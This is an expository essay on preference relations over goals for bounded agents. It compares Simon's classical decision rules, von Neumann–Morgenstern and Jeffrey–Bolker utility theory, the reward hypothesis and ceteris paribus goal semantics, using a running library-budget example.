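# Preference relations over goals for agents that cannot foresee outcomes

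## Why an agent with limited knowledge cannot score its goals by their outcomes

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the results of its choice matter to it. Most economists, philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists who use it start by listing the available actions and everything that might follow from each. They then assign a number to every possible result and choose the action with the best numbers. This method suits an agent that knows a great deal. But people, organisations and machines are mostly bounded agents, which must decide with limited information, time and computing power, and usually cannot list everything that might happen.

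In decision theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that specifies everything the agent cares about. A goal is a condition the agent may try to bring about, such as a sound roof, and many different outcomes would satisfy it. Omniscient evaluation means scoring goals or actions as if the agent knew every possible outcome, its value and its probability. A preference relation is only a set of judgements of the form "X is at least as good as Y", and an agent can make some of these judgements about its goals without making others.

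Suppose a library manager has a budget of 10 and four possible goals. Repairing the roof (R) would cost 6, opening in the evenings (H) 4, digitising the archive (D) 4, and opening a branch (B) 7. She ranks R above both H and D, and both of those above B, but she has made no judgement between H and D. Most managers would find this ordinary, but the classical theory does not allow a pair of goals to be left unjudged.

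### The classical model

The usual starting point is Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which lays out the parts of the classical theory before Simon proposes his own. The agent has a set A of alternatives and may consider only some of them. A pay-off function V gives each outcome s in a set S a number V(s), its value to the agent. For each alternative a, the agent has information about which outcomes might follow, a subset of S that Simon wrote as $S_a$. Sometimes the agent also has a probability $P_a(s)$ for each of those outcomes, and these probabilities add up to 1 for each alternative.

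Simon then gave three rules for choosing. Under the max-min rule the agent assumes that the worst will happen whatever it does, and picks the alternative whose worst outcome is least bad:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{s \in S_a} V(s)$$

Under the probabilistic rule, better known as maximising expected value, it weights each pay-off by its probability, adds up, and picks the largest total:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \sum_{s \in S_a} P_a(s)\,V(s)$$

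The certainty rule applies in the easy case, where the agent knows that each alternative leads to exactly one outcome. The agent then chooses the alternative whose outcome has the highest pay-off.

These rules can rank the same goals differently. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager could put numbers on the two goals she has not ranked. Evening opening has a pay-off of 9 if the public comes and 2 if it stays at home, while digitising the archive has a pay-off of 5 either way. Max-min ranks the archive higher because its worst pay-off is 5, compared with 2 for evening opening. Under expected value, the ranking depends on the probability p that the public comes. Evening opening has an expected value of 9p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 5 only when p is above 3/7. It is 6.9 at p = 0.7, above the archive's 5, but 4.1 at p = 0.3, below it. A manager who has never opened in the evening has very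 little evidence about whether p is above 3/7.

The rules also differ in whether they need numerical pay-offs or only an ordering of the outcomes. Simon remarked that an ordering is enough for many purposes, and that he assumed numerical pay-offs mainly to keep the discussion simple. Max-min and the certainty rule need only an ordering. Expected value adds and multiplies pay-offs, so it also depends on the distances between them. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey for artificial intelligence researchers, illustrated the difference by noting that the tenth smallest person in a room is not necessarily twice as tall as the fifth smallest. In the library case, replacing the pay-off of 9 with 20 leaves the order of the pay-offs and the max-min choice unchanged, but lowers the threshold for p from 3/7 to 1/6.

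### What the manager would have to know

Simon thought these requirements severe, and it is worth going through them with the library in mind.

To score her goals by their outcomes, an agent must be able to specify every outcome exactly, so there can be no "unanticipated consequences", as Simon called them. She must assign a definite pay-off, or at least a definite range, to each outcome. The pay-offs must form a complete order, so that she can say of any two outcomes which is better or that they are equally good, and her answers must be consistent. To use expected value, she also needs a probability for every outcome.

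Her alternatives are the sets of goals she can afford. With a budget of 10, there are eight: no goals, R alone, H alone, D alone, B alone, R with H, R with D, and H with D. Every other combination costs at least 11. If the theory required her only to rank these eight sets, that would be reasonable.

The number of possible outcomes makes scoring them impractical. Suppose ten uncertain factors affect how each plan turns out (such as winter rainfall, building costs, staff turnover and the council's next grant), and each can be low, middling or high. These factors can combine in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. Eight sets of goals would then have 472,392 pay-offs, and calculating expected value would also require nearly as many probabilities. If the manager spent one minute on each pay-off, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, she would need just under four years, and an eleventh factor would triple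 that time.

The count assumes that she has to judge every combination separately. If the effects of the ten factors added up, she would need only thirty numbers for each set of goals, or 240 in all. But she would have to know that they add up, and they probably don't, because heavy rain matters far more to a library that has done no work on its roof. A computer could do the arithmetic, but she would still have to judge what each of the 472,392 situations is worth to her.

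No amount of computing helps with factors she has not thought of. Her ten factors are only the ones she knows are uncertain. If a university two streets away decides next spring to open its own reading room to the public, none of her 59,049 descriptions contains that fact, so none of them is an outcome in the required sense.

### Simon's objections

Simon first objected that there was a complete lack of evidence that people perform these computations in a choice of any complexity. He admitted that his own evidence was thin too. He relied on introspection and what he called "casual empiricism", and he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious. As psychology, his objection is little more than a challenge to the other side to produce evidence.

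Simon's chess estimate is more solid because it is mostly arithmetic. He took two positions from the middle of a game and looked sixteen moves ahead, eight for each player. With a little over thirty legal moves at every turn, there are roughly 10²⁴ possible continuations. A machine checking a billion of them a second would need more than thirty million years. Simon used a cruder kind of search and examined fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

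In the crude search, White chooses a 20th move without valuing every position that the game might reach by the 30th. White has a rough idea of which positions are clearly won, and looks for a move that leads to one of them if Black cooperates. White then checks Black's other replies. If one of them leads to a position that is not clearly won, White drops the move and tries another. If White discovers other winning positions along the way, White adds them to the list of targets. White uses only three pay-offs (won, drawn and lost) and looks for a good move rather than the best move that the classical theory requires.

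Simon called the estimate rough, and it rests on only two positions, but a gap of twenty-two orders of magnitude would remain large even if the estimate were off by several. He reported how many lines he examined but not how good the resulting moves were. He also pointed out that the reduction in search depends on a fact about chess, that players can recognize a decent share of won positions as won. Otherwise, the search would find nothing.

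Chess is also a favourable case for the classical theory, because the rules fix what can happen and nobody disputes that winning beats drawing. The agent knows the rules and the pay-offs, so the estimate isolates the limit of computation. The library manager faces that limit and also does not know what may happen or is unsure what it would be worth.

Simon's other main complaint was that an agent may not know what an outcome is worth. Someone comparing two jobs looks at salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, which have no common scale. A committee has the same problem when its members want different things. Economists commonly impose a complete order from outside, for instance by drawing curves through the combinations that a person supposedly finds equally good. Simon replied that the agent generally doesn't have the weights such an order needs. He instead asked only that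 each component reach a satisfactory level.

This approach was later called bounded rationality, a term that first appeared in a book Simon published in 1957, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024). Doyle had credited the 1955 article with introducing it.

### A standard or a method?

A defender of the classical theory can accept everything so far. As Doyle explained, under the theory a rational agent chooses what is in fact best by its own preferences, but it does not have to work out what that is. A traveller may choose well by luck, or by copying a better-informed companion, without comparing any options. On this reading, Simon showed that people cannot use the theory as a procedure for choosing, but it remains a standard for judging their choices.

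That seems right, but it doesn't help the manager, who has to decide before anyone can judge the result. A standard she cannot apply gives her no reason to pick one plan over another. If the traveller has grounds to think that the companion knows better, the traveller is relying on those grounds rather than on a sum over outcomes.

Giarlotta and Petralia report that George Stigler defended the classical theory in another way in 1961, by counting the cost of computing among the other costs. On this view, a manager who stops thinking early is still maximising, because further thought would have cost her more than it was worth. Simon had addressed this argument six years earlier. He agreed that one could speak of an optimal amount of persistence if the agent knew the cost of discovering further alternatives, but his central claim was that the agent does not know it.

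He gave an example in the paper's appendix. A man selling a house receives offers day by day and must decide each day what price to accept. There is an optimal answer: today's acceptance price should equal the price he can expect if he does not sell today and sets his later prices optimally. He can calculate it by starting from a final day on which he is certain to sell and working backwards. But for that he needs the probability of every possible offer on every later day, which is more information than he needed for the original problem of saying yes or no to a bid. Moving the optimisation up a level has made the demand for knowledge worse. (Simon's seller, lacking these figures, starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts.)

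### The same difficulty for machines

The computer scientists Wang and Hammer argued in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015) that even a well-built machine would face this difficulty. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system meant to handle problems of any kind, including ones its designers did not foresee. Wang and Hammer identified four assumptions that decision theory shares with reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from numerical rewards.

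One assumption about the task is that the agent selects the best action from a complete list. Wang and Hammer objected that a general-purpose system has no such list, since it builds its actions out of simpler ones and can build endlessly many. Much of deciding is coming up with the options. Simon had noticed something similar when he gave students and friends a problem that offered a choice between very large profits and ruin, at odds they could not calculate. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the alternatives he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

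The assumption about belief is that the agent holds a probability distribution over the states that might follow each action. Wang and Hammer said that in practice, actions have consequences nobody anticipated, and even the anticipated ones seldom fully describe a state. They also said that an agent's beliefs may contradict each other without its noticing, in which case they correspond to no probability distribution.

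The classical theory also makes an assumption about desire, which is that a single function gives every state a value. An agent with several conflicting goals usually cannot construct such a function in the time it has, and its goals change as it goes along. Wang and Hammer concluded that how desirable a situation is should count as part of the problem to be solved, whereas the classical theory takes it as given.

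One assumption is that the agent can carry out whatever computation the method needs. But even an algorithm that is efficient by the usual measures may be too slow for a particular deadline, and an agent working in real time learns its deadlines only as they arrive.

Wang and Hammer rejected treating the classical models as an ideal for every agent to approximate, though they granted that the models work well in many applications and did not claim that the assumptions always fail. They saw deciding well with enough resources and deciding well without them as different problems with different solutions. They may overstate this, since an agent that gains time and information should presumably move towards what the classical rules recommend. Still, given their distinction, we cannot simply assume that the best procedure for a bounded agent is a cut-down version of the procedure for an unbounded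 one.

The proposed alternative is NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System), a working program that needs a "preference among goals" because it cannot pursue all its goals fully and has to treat some as more important. New goals arrive while it is still working on old ones, the subgoals it derives for one purpose may obstruct another, and even compatible goals compete for processing time.

However, NARS does this with numbers. Each goal has two values: the share of its known consequences that are good for the system's other goals, and a measure of how much evidence that share is based on. With w pieces of evidence, the second value is w/(w + 1), so a goal with three good consequences out of four has the values 0.75 and 0.8. The system revises both values as it considers more of its goals. NARS is thus evidence that a machine can choose among goals without scoring complete outcomes, but not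 that bare comparisons are preferable to numerical scores. Wang and Hammer offered it to show that such a design is feasible, and did not compare its choices with those of a classical planner.

In *Against Optimality*, the philosopher John Pollock made a different objection to the expected-value approach, using the example of a robotic rover on an unexplored planet. He argued that an agent cannot evaluate plans directly by their expected values, because plans differ in scope and interact with plans the agent has already adopted. In the library example, "repair the roof and open in the evenings" has a wider scope than "repair the roof", so a higher score for the larger plan is no reason to think the smaller one is a mistake. Scoring B, opening the branch, by itself also leaves out the fact that B rules out every other goal, because it would leave only 3 in the budget and the others all cost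 more.

### What a preference relation is

A remark by Doyle explains why one might want to combine goals and preferences. A goal, as AI researchers generally use the term, specifies what the agent wants but not how that compares with other things it wants. Utilities, the numbers that represent preferences, allow those comparisons, but specifying them for the infinity of conceivable circumstances gives the agent nothing to focus on, whereas a short list of goals gives it a focus. A preference relation over goals is an attempt to keep the short list and add the comparisons.

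The usual definitions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, start from a single notion, "at least as good as", written ≽. Two others follow from it:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X is at least as good as Y, and Y is not at least as good as X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: each is at least as good as the other.

A pair can also be unranked, meaning that the agent judges neither item to be at least as good as the other. The manager's H and D are unranked. If she were indifferent, she would have compared evening opening with the archive and found them equally good, but she has reached no verdict.

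A relation is complete if it ranks every pair. It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. The manager's relation is transitive. She puts the roof above evening opening and evening opening above the branch, so she is committed to putting the roof above the branch. Her relation is not complete, because it does not rank H against D.

A utility function assigns numbers to items so that preferred items get higher numbers. Doyle noted that an agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can always represent them this way, at least when the list of items is finite. The manager's preferences are incomplete because she has not compared H and D. The numbers 3 for R, 2 for H, 1 for D and 0 for B fit every judgement she has made, but so do 3 for R, 1 for H, 2 for D and 0 for B. The first assignment ranks H above D, the second ranks D above H, and giving them the same number would mean they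 are equally good, but she has made none of these judgements.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three sources of such gaps. The manager may have a preference between evenings and archive that she would discover if she thought harder or looked something up. Her present attitudes may leave the matter unsettled, so that she could reasonably fill the gap in more than one way. Or the two goals may serve values that she cannot compare at all, just as someone might be unable to say whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. More information helps in the first case but may not help in the third.

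A gap in a person's preferences often does no harm. If she can choose only one of five objects and knows she prefers the first to all the others, she does not need to rank the other four. Likewise, if the manager could pursue only one goal, she would repair the roof, and it would not matter that she has not compared H and D. But it does matter here, because after the roof she has 4 left in her budget, exactly enough for one of them.

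Logicians usually define preference relations over items that exclude one another. Outcomes always do, because things can turn out in only one way, but goals need not. The manager can have both the roof and the evenings, so her judgement that R is better than H cannot simply mean that she would rather live in the world where R comes true than in the one where H does. Each goal comes true in many worlds, and some of those worlds include both.

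## What a preference relation saves and what it still assumes

The library manager's judgements about her four goals seem to take far less work than the 472,392 pay-offs she would need to score her plans by their outcomes. A defender of omniscient evaluation can reply that her job was easier only because she ranked goals rather than outcomes. If she had to rank every outcome and leave no pair unranked, she would do at least as much work as someone who scores them.

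### The cost of a complete ranking

Arithmetic supports this reply. The 472,392 outcomes form about 112 billion pairs. Transitivity lets her skip most of them, because she can place each new outcome by comparing it with the one in the middle of her ranked list so far, then with the middle of whichever half it falls in, and so on. But no method of sorting by pairs can guarantee a full ranking with fewer than about 8.2 million comparisons. At one minute each, these would take her nearly seventy years, compared with just under four for writing down the pay-offs.

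She would also get less from a ranking than from a utility function, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one pay-off is than another, and she would need that to calculate expected value. To get everything a utility function provides, she would also have to rank gambles, which give each of several outcomes with a fixed probability.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out what a ranking of gambles amounts to. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, now applied to all gambles. To state the others, write pA + (1 − p)B for a gamble that gives A with probability p and B otherwise. Then, for all gambles A, B and C:

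- Independence: A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then there is some p from 0 to 1 at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.

According to the theorem, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that

$$A \succeq B \iff u(A) \ge u(B), \qquad u\Big(\sum_i p_i h_i\Big) = \sum_i p_i\,u(h_i)$$

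where the $h_i$ are the outcomes in a gamble and the $p_i$ their probabilities. So the agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

The utilities can be derived from the manager's preferences. Let her best outcome (a sound roof and busy evenings) have utility 1, and her worst (a leaking roof and locked doors) utility 0. To find the utility of a sound roof with quiet evenings, she looks for the probability p at which she would be equally happy with that outcome for certain or with a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That probability, say 0.7, is the outcome's utility. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists, and completeness guarantees that she can make every comparison needed to find it.

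The relation even captures strength of preference. As Bowling and colleagues point out, if A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D, then u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C), so the agent is indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C. An agent who can rank every gamble therefore has a utility function, even if no one writes it down, and the objection is right about relations of this kind.

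The axioms also exclude some goals that seem ordinary. Suppose the manager wants as many evening visitors as possible, provided that her maintenance fund doesn't run a deficit on average. Plan A brings 400 visitors and leaves the fund balanced. Plan B brings 600 visitors and a deficit of 1. She prefers A, because B runs a deficit. Now combine each plan with an even chance of C, which brings no visitors and a surplus of 1. The gamble on A or C averages 200 visitors and a surplus of 0.5, while the gamble on B or C averages 300 visitors and a balanced fund. Neither gamble runs a deficit on average, so she prefers the one containing B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a case with the same structure and conclude that such objectives fall outside their account of goals, though one could also conclude that the account is too narrow.

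### Rewards as a notation for preferences

Bowling and colleagues restated the axioms to test the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward. They described goals as preferences over gambles on histories, where a history is a finite sequence of what the agent observes and does. If the four axioms hold, a designer can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before, so a bounded agent may not remember enough to compute it.

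Designers of learning programs usually prefer a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. For a Markov reward to exist, preferences must also satisfy an axiom on timing. Let t be a single step, t·A the gamble A with that step put in front of it, and γ(t) a discount between 0 and 1. The axiom requires that for all A, B and t,

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

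The utility gap between t·A and t·B must be γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Bowling and colleagues proved that a relation satisfies all five axioms exactly when there is a reward function r with u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Suppose A is worth 10 to the manager, B is worth 4, and t is a year of building work with a reward of −2 and a discount of 0.9. If the building work comes first, A is worth 7 and B is worth 1.6, so the gap shrinks from 6 to 5.4.

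Under this axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference but never reverse it. A library manager who wants her exhibitions to alternate between art and local history breaks the axiom, because she always prefers whichever one she did not show last year. Bowling and colleagues discuss a similar case and cite later work that fixes the problem by constructing a richer description of the agent's current state, which for the library would have to include last year's exhibition.

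*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats reward as notation and preferences over ways of behaving as what the notation means. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because changing the zero point and the unit leaves every preference unchanged. Other changes to the rewards do alter the preferences. For example, if a runner gets a reward for every improvement on yesterday's time but no matching penalty for slowing down, the best policy is to keep slowing down and improving again forever.

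This makes preferences more basic than rewards, but it doesn't make them easier to describe or compute. Two notations with the same meaning can differ greatly in how easy they are to use. In Abel and Ho's example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to much the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid. They also note that researchers studying goals have so far said little about how complex preferences are to describe or compute. In their catalogue of goal notations, they classify satisficing, Simon's rule of accepting whatever is good enough, as able to express more than a Markov reward, but list its computational advantages as unknown.

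### Three ways of asking for less

The objection does not apply to the manager's own relation, because it contains much less than a ranking of gambles. She compares broad conditions, such as a sound roof, instead of full outcomes, leaves a pair unranked, and can put off a comparison until a choice depends on it.

Her four goals form six pairs. She has judged four of these pairs directly, instead of specifying 472,392 pay-offs. Her preference between the roof (R) and the branch (B) follows by transitivity, so only evening opening (H) and the archive (D) remain unranked relative to each other.

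Nearly all of this saving comes from the coarseness of the goals. Scoring the four goals directly would have taken only four numbers, which is fewer than the six pairs. But comparisons require less precision than scores. She can rank the roof above evening opening without deciding how much better it is or naming a probability at which she would gamble one against the other.

Leaving pairs unranked saves her less here, since it concerns only H and D, but that comparison may be the hardest one. A theory can also drop the completeness axiom. Bowling and colleagues cite the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without it in 1962. Some philosophers argue that leaving pairs unranked is irrational, but the mathematics does not require a theory of preference to rule it out.

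How much effort she saves by waiting depends on what she will have to choose between. If the council cut her budget from 10 to 6, she could afford the roof, the evenings or the archive, but only one of them, and she would need just two judgements: R over H and R over D. With a budget of 4, her decision would depend entirely on the one pair she had not compared.

### Preferences over propositions

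A broad condition such as "the library opens in the evenings" might turn out well or badly, so it isn't obvious what the manager is valuing when she ranks it. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, compares two versions of expected utility theory that deal with this difficulty differently.

The statistician Leonard Savage separated states of nature, which the agent does not control, from consequences, which the agent cares about. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Each consequence has a utility, and the utility of an act is the average of its consequences' utilities, weighted by the probabilities of the states. In the library example, the states would be the public coming or staying at home, and the utilities of the consequences would be the pay-offs of 9 and 2 for evening opening.

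Broome doubts that anyone can, in principle, draw the line between acts and consequences. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. But the swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think cramp and drowning are. Broome concedes that one can often find a workable line in a practical problem, and that complete possible worlds might serve as true consequences. A bounded agent can use the workable line, but it cannot describe complete worlds.

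The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew no such line, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms for his theory. Preferences, utilities and probabilities all belong to propositions, and one can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A goal such as "the library opens in the evenings" fits this description as it stands. If A₁ and A₂ are propositions that cannot both be true, and A is the proposition that one or the other is, then

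$$U(A) = \frac{P(A_1)\,U(A_1) + P(A_2)\,U(A_2)}{P(A_1) + P(A_2)}$$

The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is.

For the manager, let A be "the library opens in the evenings", A₁ "it opens and the public comes", and A₂ "it opens and the public stays at home". Suppose A₁ has a probability of 0.28 and a utility of 9, and A₂ has a probability of 0.12 and a utility of 2. Then U(A) = (0.28 × 9 + 0.12 × 2)/0.40 = 6.9. The 9 can itself be an average over more specific cases. She might split A₁ into a case where the old heating copes with the crowds (probability 0.21, utility 10) and one where it fails (probability 0.07, utility 6). Their probability-weighted average is 9, so U(A) is still 6.9. If the average had been 7, she would have had to revise one of her earlier figures.

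In Bolker's version the manager can always make another split, so there are no final outcomes. This suits an agent that keeps thinking of new factors. If she realizes that the university might open its reading room to the public, she can divide A on that question instead of redoing her list of outcomes, as the classical scheme would require.

Jeffrey's theory also gives one meaning to preferring R to H when she could have both. She prefers R if worlds with a sound roof are worth more on average than worlds with evening opening, and worlds that have both are included in each average.

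#### What Jeffrey's theory gives up

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires preferences over gambles that could never take place, such as Broome's example of a coin toss that settles tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey's theory uses the probabilities the agent actually gives to propositions, and it replaces independence with an averaging axiom: if A and B cannot both be true and A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A or B) ≻ B. Broome points out that this axiom is much weaker than independence, which covers mixtures with every possible probability.

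As a result, preferences reveal less about the agent. Suppose the manager gives "the public comes" a probability of 0.5 and a utility of 1, and "the public stays at home" a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −1. Her average utility, weighted by probability, is 0. If the first pair of figures becomes 0.75 and ⅔, and the second becomes 0.25 and −2, the average is still 0 and she ranks the two propositions in the same order. Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows a matching change to the probabilities and utilities of all her other propositions, provided that none of them originally had a utility of −2 or lower. So her preferences alone may not settle whether she thinks the public is more likely to come than not.

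Jeffrey's way of calculating utilities also confuses causes with evidence, as Broome illustrates with a pair of twins. Each twin can act nicely or nastily. They get 5 each if both are nice and 1 each if both are nasty. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. Because the twins think alike, each has a 90 per cent chance of doing what the other does. Acting nicely then has a utility of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Acting nicely therefore has the higher utility, even though each twin would get more by being nasty whatever the other does.

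Broome accepts this as a weakness in a theory of decision, but thinks the theory is sound as an account of valuation, since a twin who learned she was going to act nicely would have good reason to be pleased. The distinction matters for goals. If the library mostly opens in the evenings in years when the council is generous, Jeffrey's averages rate "the library opens in the evenings" more highly because of the generosity, even though opening in the evenings would not cause it. The manager can use these averages to judge which news she would welcome, but before spending money on a goal, she has to ask what pursuing it would cause.

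### Doing without complete worlds

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, used Jeffrey's theory to argue that a rational agent doesn't need a utility function over complete worlds. He was arguing against a view he called reductive utility, which he suspected many people held without stating it. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, its preferences are a function that gives each configuration a number, and a computer could calculate that function to any accuracy. If the agent cares about beauty and the universe consists of quarks, the function must somehow detect beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

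Demski preferred to start from the things an agent can think about, which include tables and chairs as well as quarks. The agent evaluates these directly, and its evaluations only have to be consistent when it divides a proposition into cases. Demski found it hard to believe that humans have even an approximate utility function, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

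His main example is a button that an agent can push on any day it likes. It gets 10 if it ever pushes the button and −10 if it never does. To calculate the utility of a complete world, a program would search through the days for the one on which the agent pushes. If there is no such day, the program searches for ever, so no computer can calculate this utility function. But the agent needs only a probability q that it will ever push, which makes the expected utility 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10. Suppose it starts with a probability of ½ for never pushing, ¼ for pushing on the first day, ⅛ for the second, and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day without a push, and −6 after two. Each update is easy. (Such an agent would of course push the button at once.)

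A reviewer of the post thought the problem of describing what the agent cares about was real, but that Jeffrey's theory was only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their values as it learns. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs utility functions that no computer can calculate, and gave a variation on the button example to show that propositions don't always help. Suppose the agent picks a computer program at random and pushes the button on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite run of days, but not the probability q that the agent ever pushes the button, because that is the probability that a random program ever stops. It therefore can't calculate the expected utility, 20q − 10, either.

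Others replied that a utility function could take as its input the agent's own rough picture of the world, which need not include quarks. Demski answered that an agent can always add another fact to such a picture, so it never has a complete world to apply the function to.

I think the reviewer's variation shows that using propositions doesn't always make preferences computable, though Demski had not quite claimed that it does. He wrote that Jeffrey and Bolker don't address computability, and that complicated beliefs can make the expectations extremely hard to calculate. The second problem is the one that matters to a library manager, because she would run out of time long before she met a question that no computer could answer. Demski is still right about the more modest point that she can have and use a view about evening opening without having a view about whole worlds.

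Jeffrey's theory still makes strong assumptions about the agent. Its axioms require a complete and transitive ranking of all propositions except the impossible one, and there are infinitely many to rank because each can be divided into others. Another axiom ensures that the agent's probabilities are coherent. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but values C differently. It can test whether A and B are equally likely by checking whether it is also indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". The axiom requires this test to give the same result for every such C. Broome admits that the axiom makes sense only to someone who already accepts expected utility, and adds that one of Savage's postulates has the same defect.

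Because the manager hasn't ranked H against D, her preferences violate Jeffrey's axioms as well as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. She can still use Jeffrey's propositions, and use his formula to check any figures she has. But Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to her, because it guarantees utilities and probabilities only for an agent that has ranked everything.

### Pollock's case for starting from evaluation

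John Pollock thought it was a mistake to start from preferences. In *Evaluative Cognition*, he allows that an agent can select its goals with "at most an ordinal measure of value", meaning a ranking. But the agent must also decide which plans to adopt, and he thought this required multiplying values by probabilities and adding the results, which it cannot do with only a ranking.

Pollock argued that an agent in a complex environment could not store a ranking and calculate the numbers from it when needed, because the ranking would be too big. Suppose that 150 simple features of a situation matter to the agent and that each may be present or absent. They combine in 2¹⁵⁰ ways, or about 10⁴⁵. (Pollock's own figure is 2³⁰⁰, which seems too high, but a ranking of either size would be too big to store.) If the agent instead stores a number for each feature and adds them, it needs a few hundred entries.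 It makes a separate entry for a combination only where adding would give the wrong answer, as with ice cream straight after a dill pickle.

A ranking can't be shortened in the same way, because the position of a combination doesn't follow from the positions of its parts. The manager judges the roof better than either evening opening or the archive alone. If the three goals are worth 6, 5 and 4, evening opening and the archive together are worth 9 and beat the roof. If they are worth 10, 3 and 2, the roof beats the pair. Both sets of numbers fit her judgements about the single goals.

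Pollock then asked where the stored numbers come from. Desires are an unreliable source because they can rest on mistakes. A woman may long to travel abroad, then find that the flights bore her and she hates the food. She may even keep saying that she likes travel, without noticing that she never enjoys it. In both cases, Pollock thought, we would criticise her attitude by pointing to how she feels while travelling. He called this feeling situation-liking and made it the final standard, corrected for false beliefs because no one wants to be happily deceived. The value of a feature is the total liking it can be expected to cause over time. To judge a plan, the agent considers only the features that the plan would change.

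Economists turned to preferences because people can't introspect a number for how much they like something. Pollock replied that people often judge quantities without numbers. They can see that one line is twice as long as another, and can draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of the areas of three irregular shapes. They can also tell whether they like one thing much more than another or only a little more. He suggested that people weigh values against probabilities in the same way, by imagining how things might go and forming an overall impression.

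This last step is the weakest, because skill with lines and areas is poor evidence of skill with values. Anyone can check an estimate of length with a ruler, but Pollock acknowledged that nobody has yet worked out the details of a comparable measure for value. His argument about storage is much better, but it applies to an agent that keeps a ranking of everything, not to one that compares a few coarse goals, leaves gaps and waits until it has to choose. The second agent still needs a way to produce comparisons, and Pollock has an account of that, which a bare preference relation lacks. He never denied that people have preferences, only that they store them. The manager may well have ranked the roof above the evenings by imagining a wet winter under each plan and noticing which she disliked more.

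Doyle and the computer scientist Michael Wellman kept utility theory as the standard and treated goals as approximations to it. On their view, the manager's four judgements are a rough substitute for a full ranking of outcomes, and they are good to the extent that they lead her to the choices the full ranking would support. She has no such ranking to check them against, but Wellman and Doyle defined a goal by comparing outcomes that differ only in whether it is met, so she can test a judgement on a few pairs without ranking the rest.

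## What it means to prefer one goal to another

The library manager prefers a sound roof to evening opening, although she could have both. Richard Jeffrey's theory defines this preference by comparing the average value of the outcomes in which each goal is met, weighted by their probabilities. Researchers who work on planning programs have looked for a rule that doesn't require probabilities and determines which outcomes she must rank above others.

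Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, rejected the simplest rule, which is that an agent with a goal prefers every outcome that satisfies it to every outcome that doesn't. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes in which it has bananas differ in how long it took to get them, how many there are and how good they are, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse for the monkey than many without. Under the rule, however, the monkey would prefer spending a week getting one rotten banana over any outcome without bananas.

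The rule does even worse with several goals. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) proved in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that it makes all partial successes equally good. Suppose the manager applies it to two goals, a sound roof and evening opening. Let X be any outcome with a sound roof and no evening opening, and Y any outcome with evening opening and a leaking roof. X is at least as good as Y because it has the sound roof, and Y is at least as good as X because it has evening opening, so she is indifferent between them. This holds whether her staff are happy in X or have all resigned. Both versions of X are as good as Y, so they are as good as each other. If she adds the archive as a third goal, achieving two of the three is no better than achieving one.

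Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks proposed a milder rule that limits how much utility can vary among the outcomes that meet a goal and among those that don't. Wellman and Doyle replied that when an agent has several goals, its other concerns can vary enough to exceed any fixed limit.

### Holding everything else fixed

When people state a preference, they usually mean that it holds with all else equal, or ceteris paribus. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who once told his wife that a round table was better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one of much the same height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table would be better than any square one.

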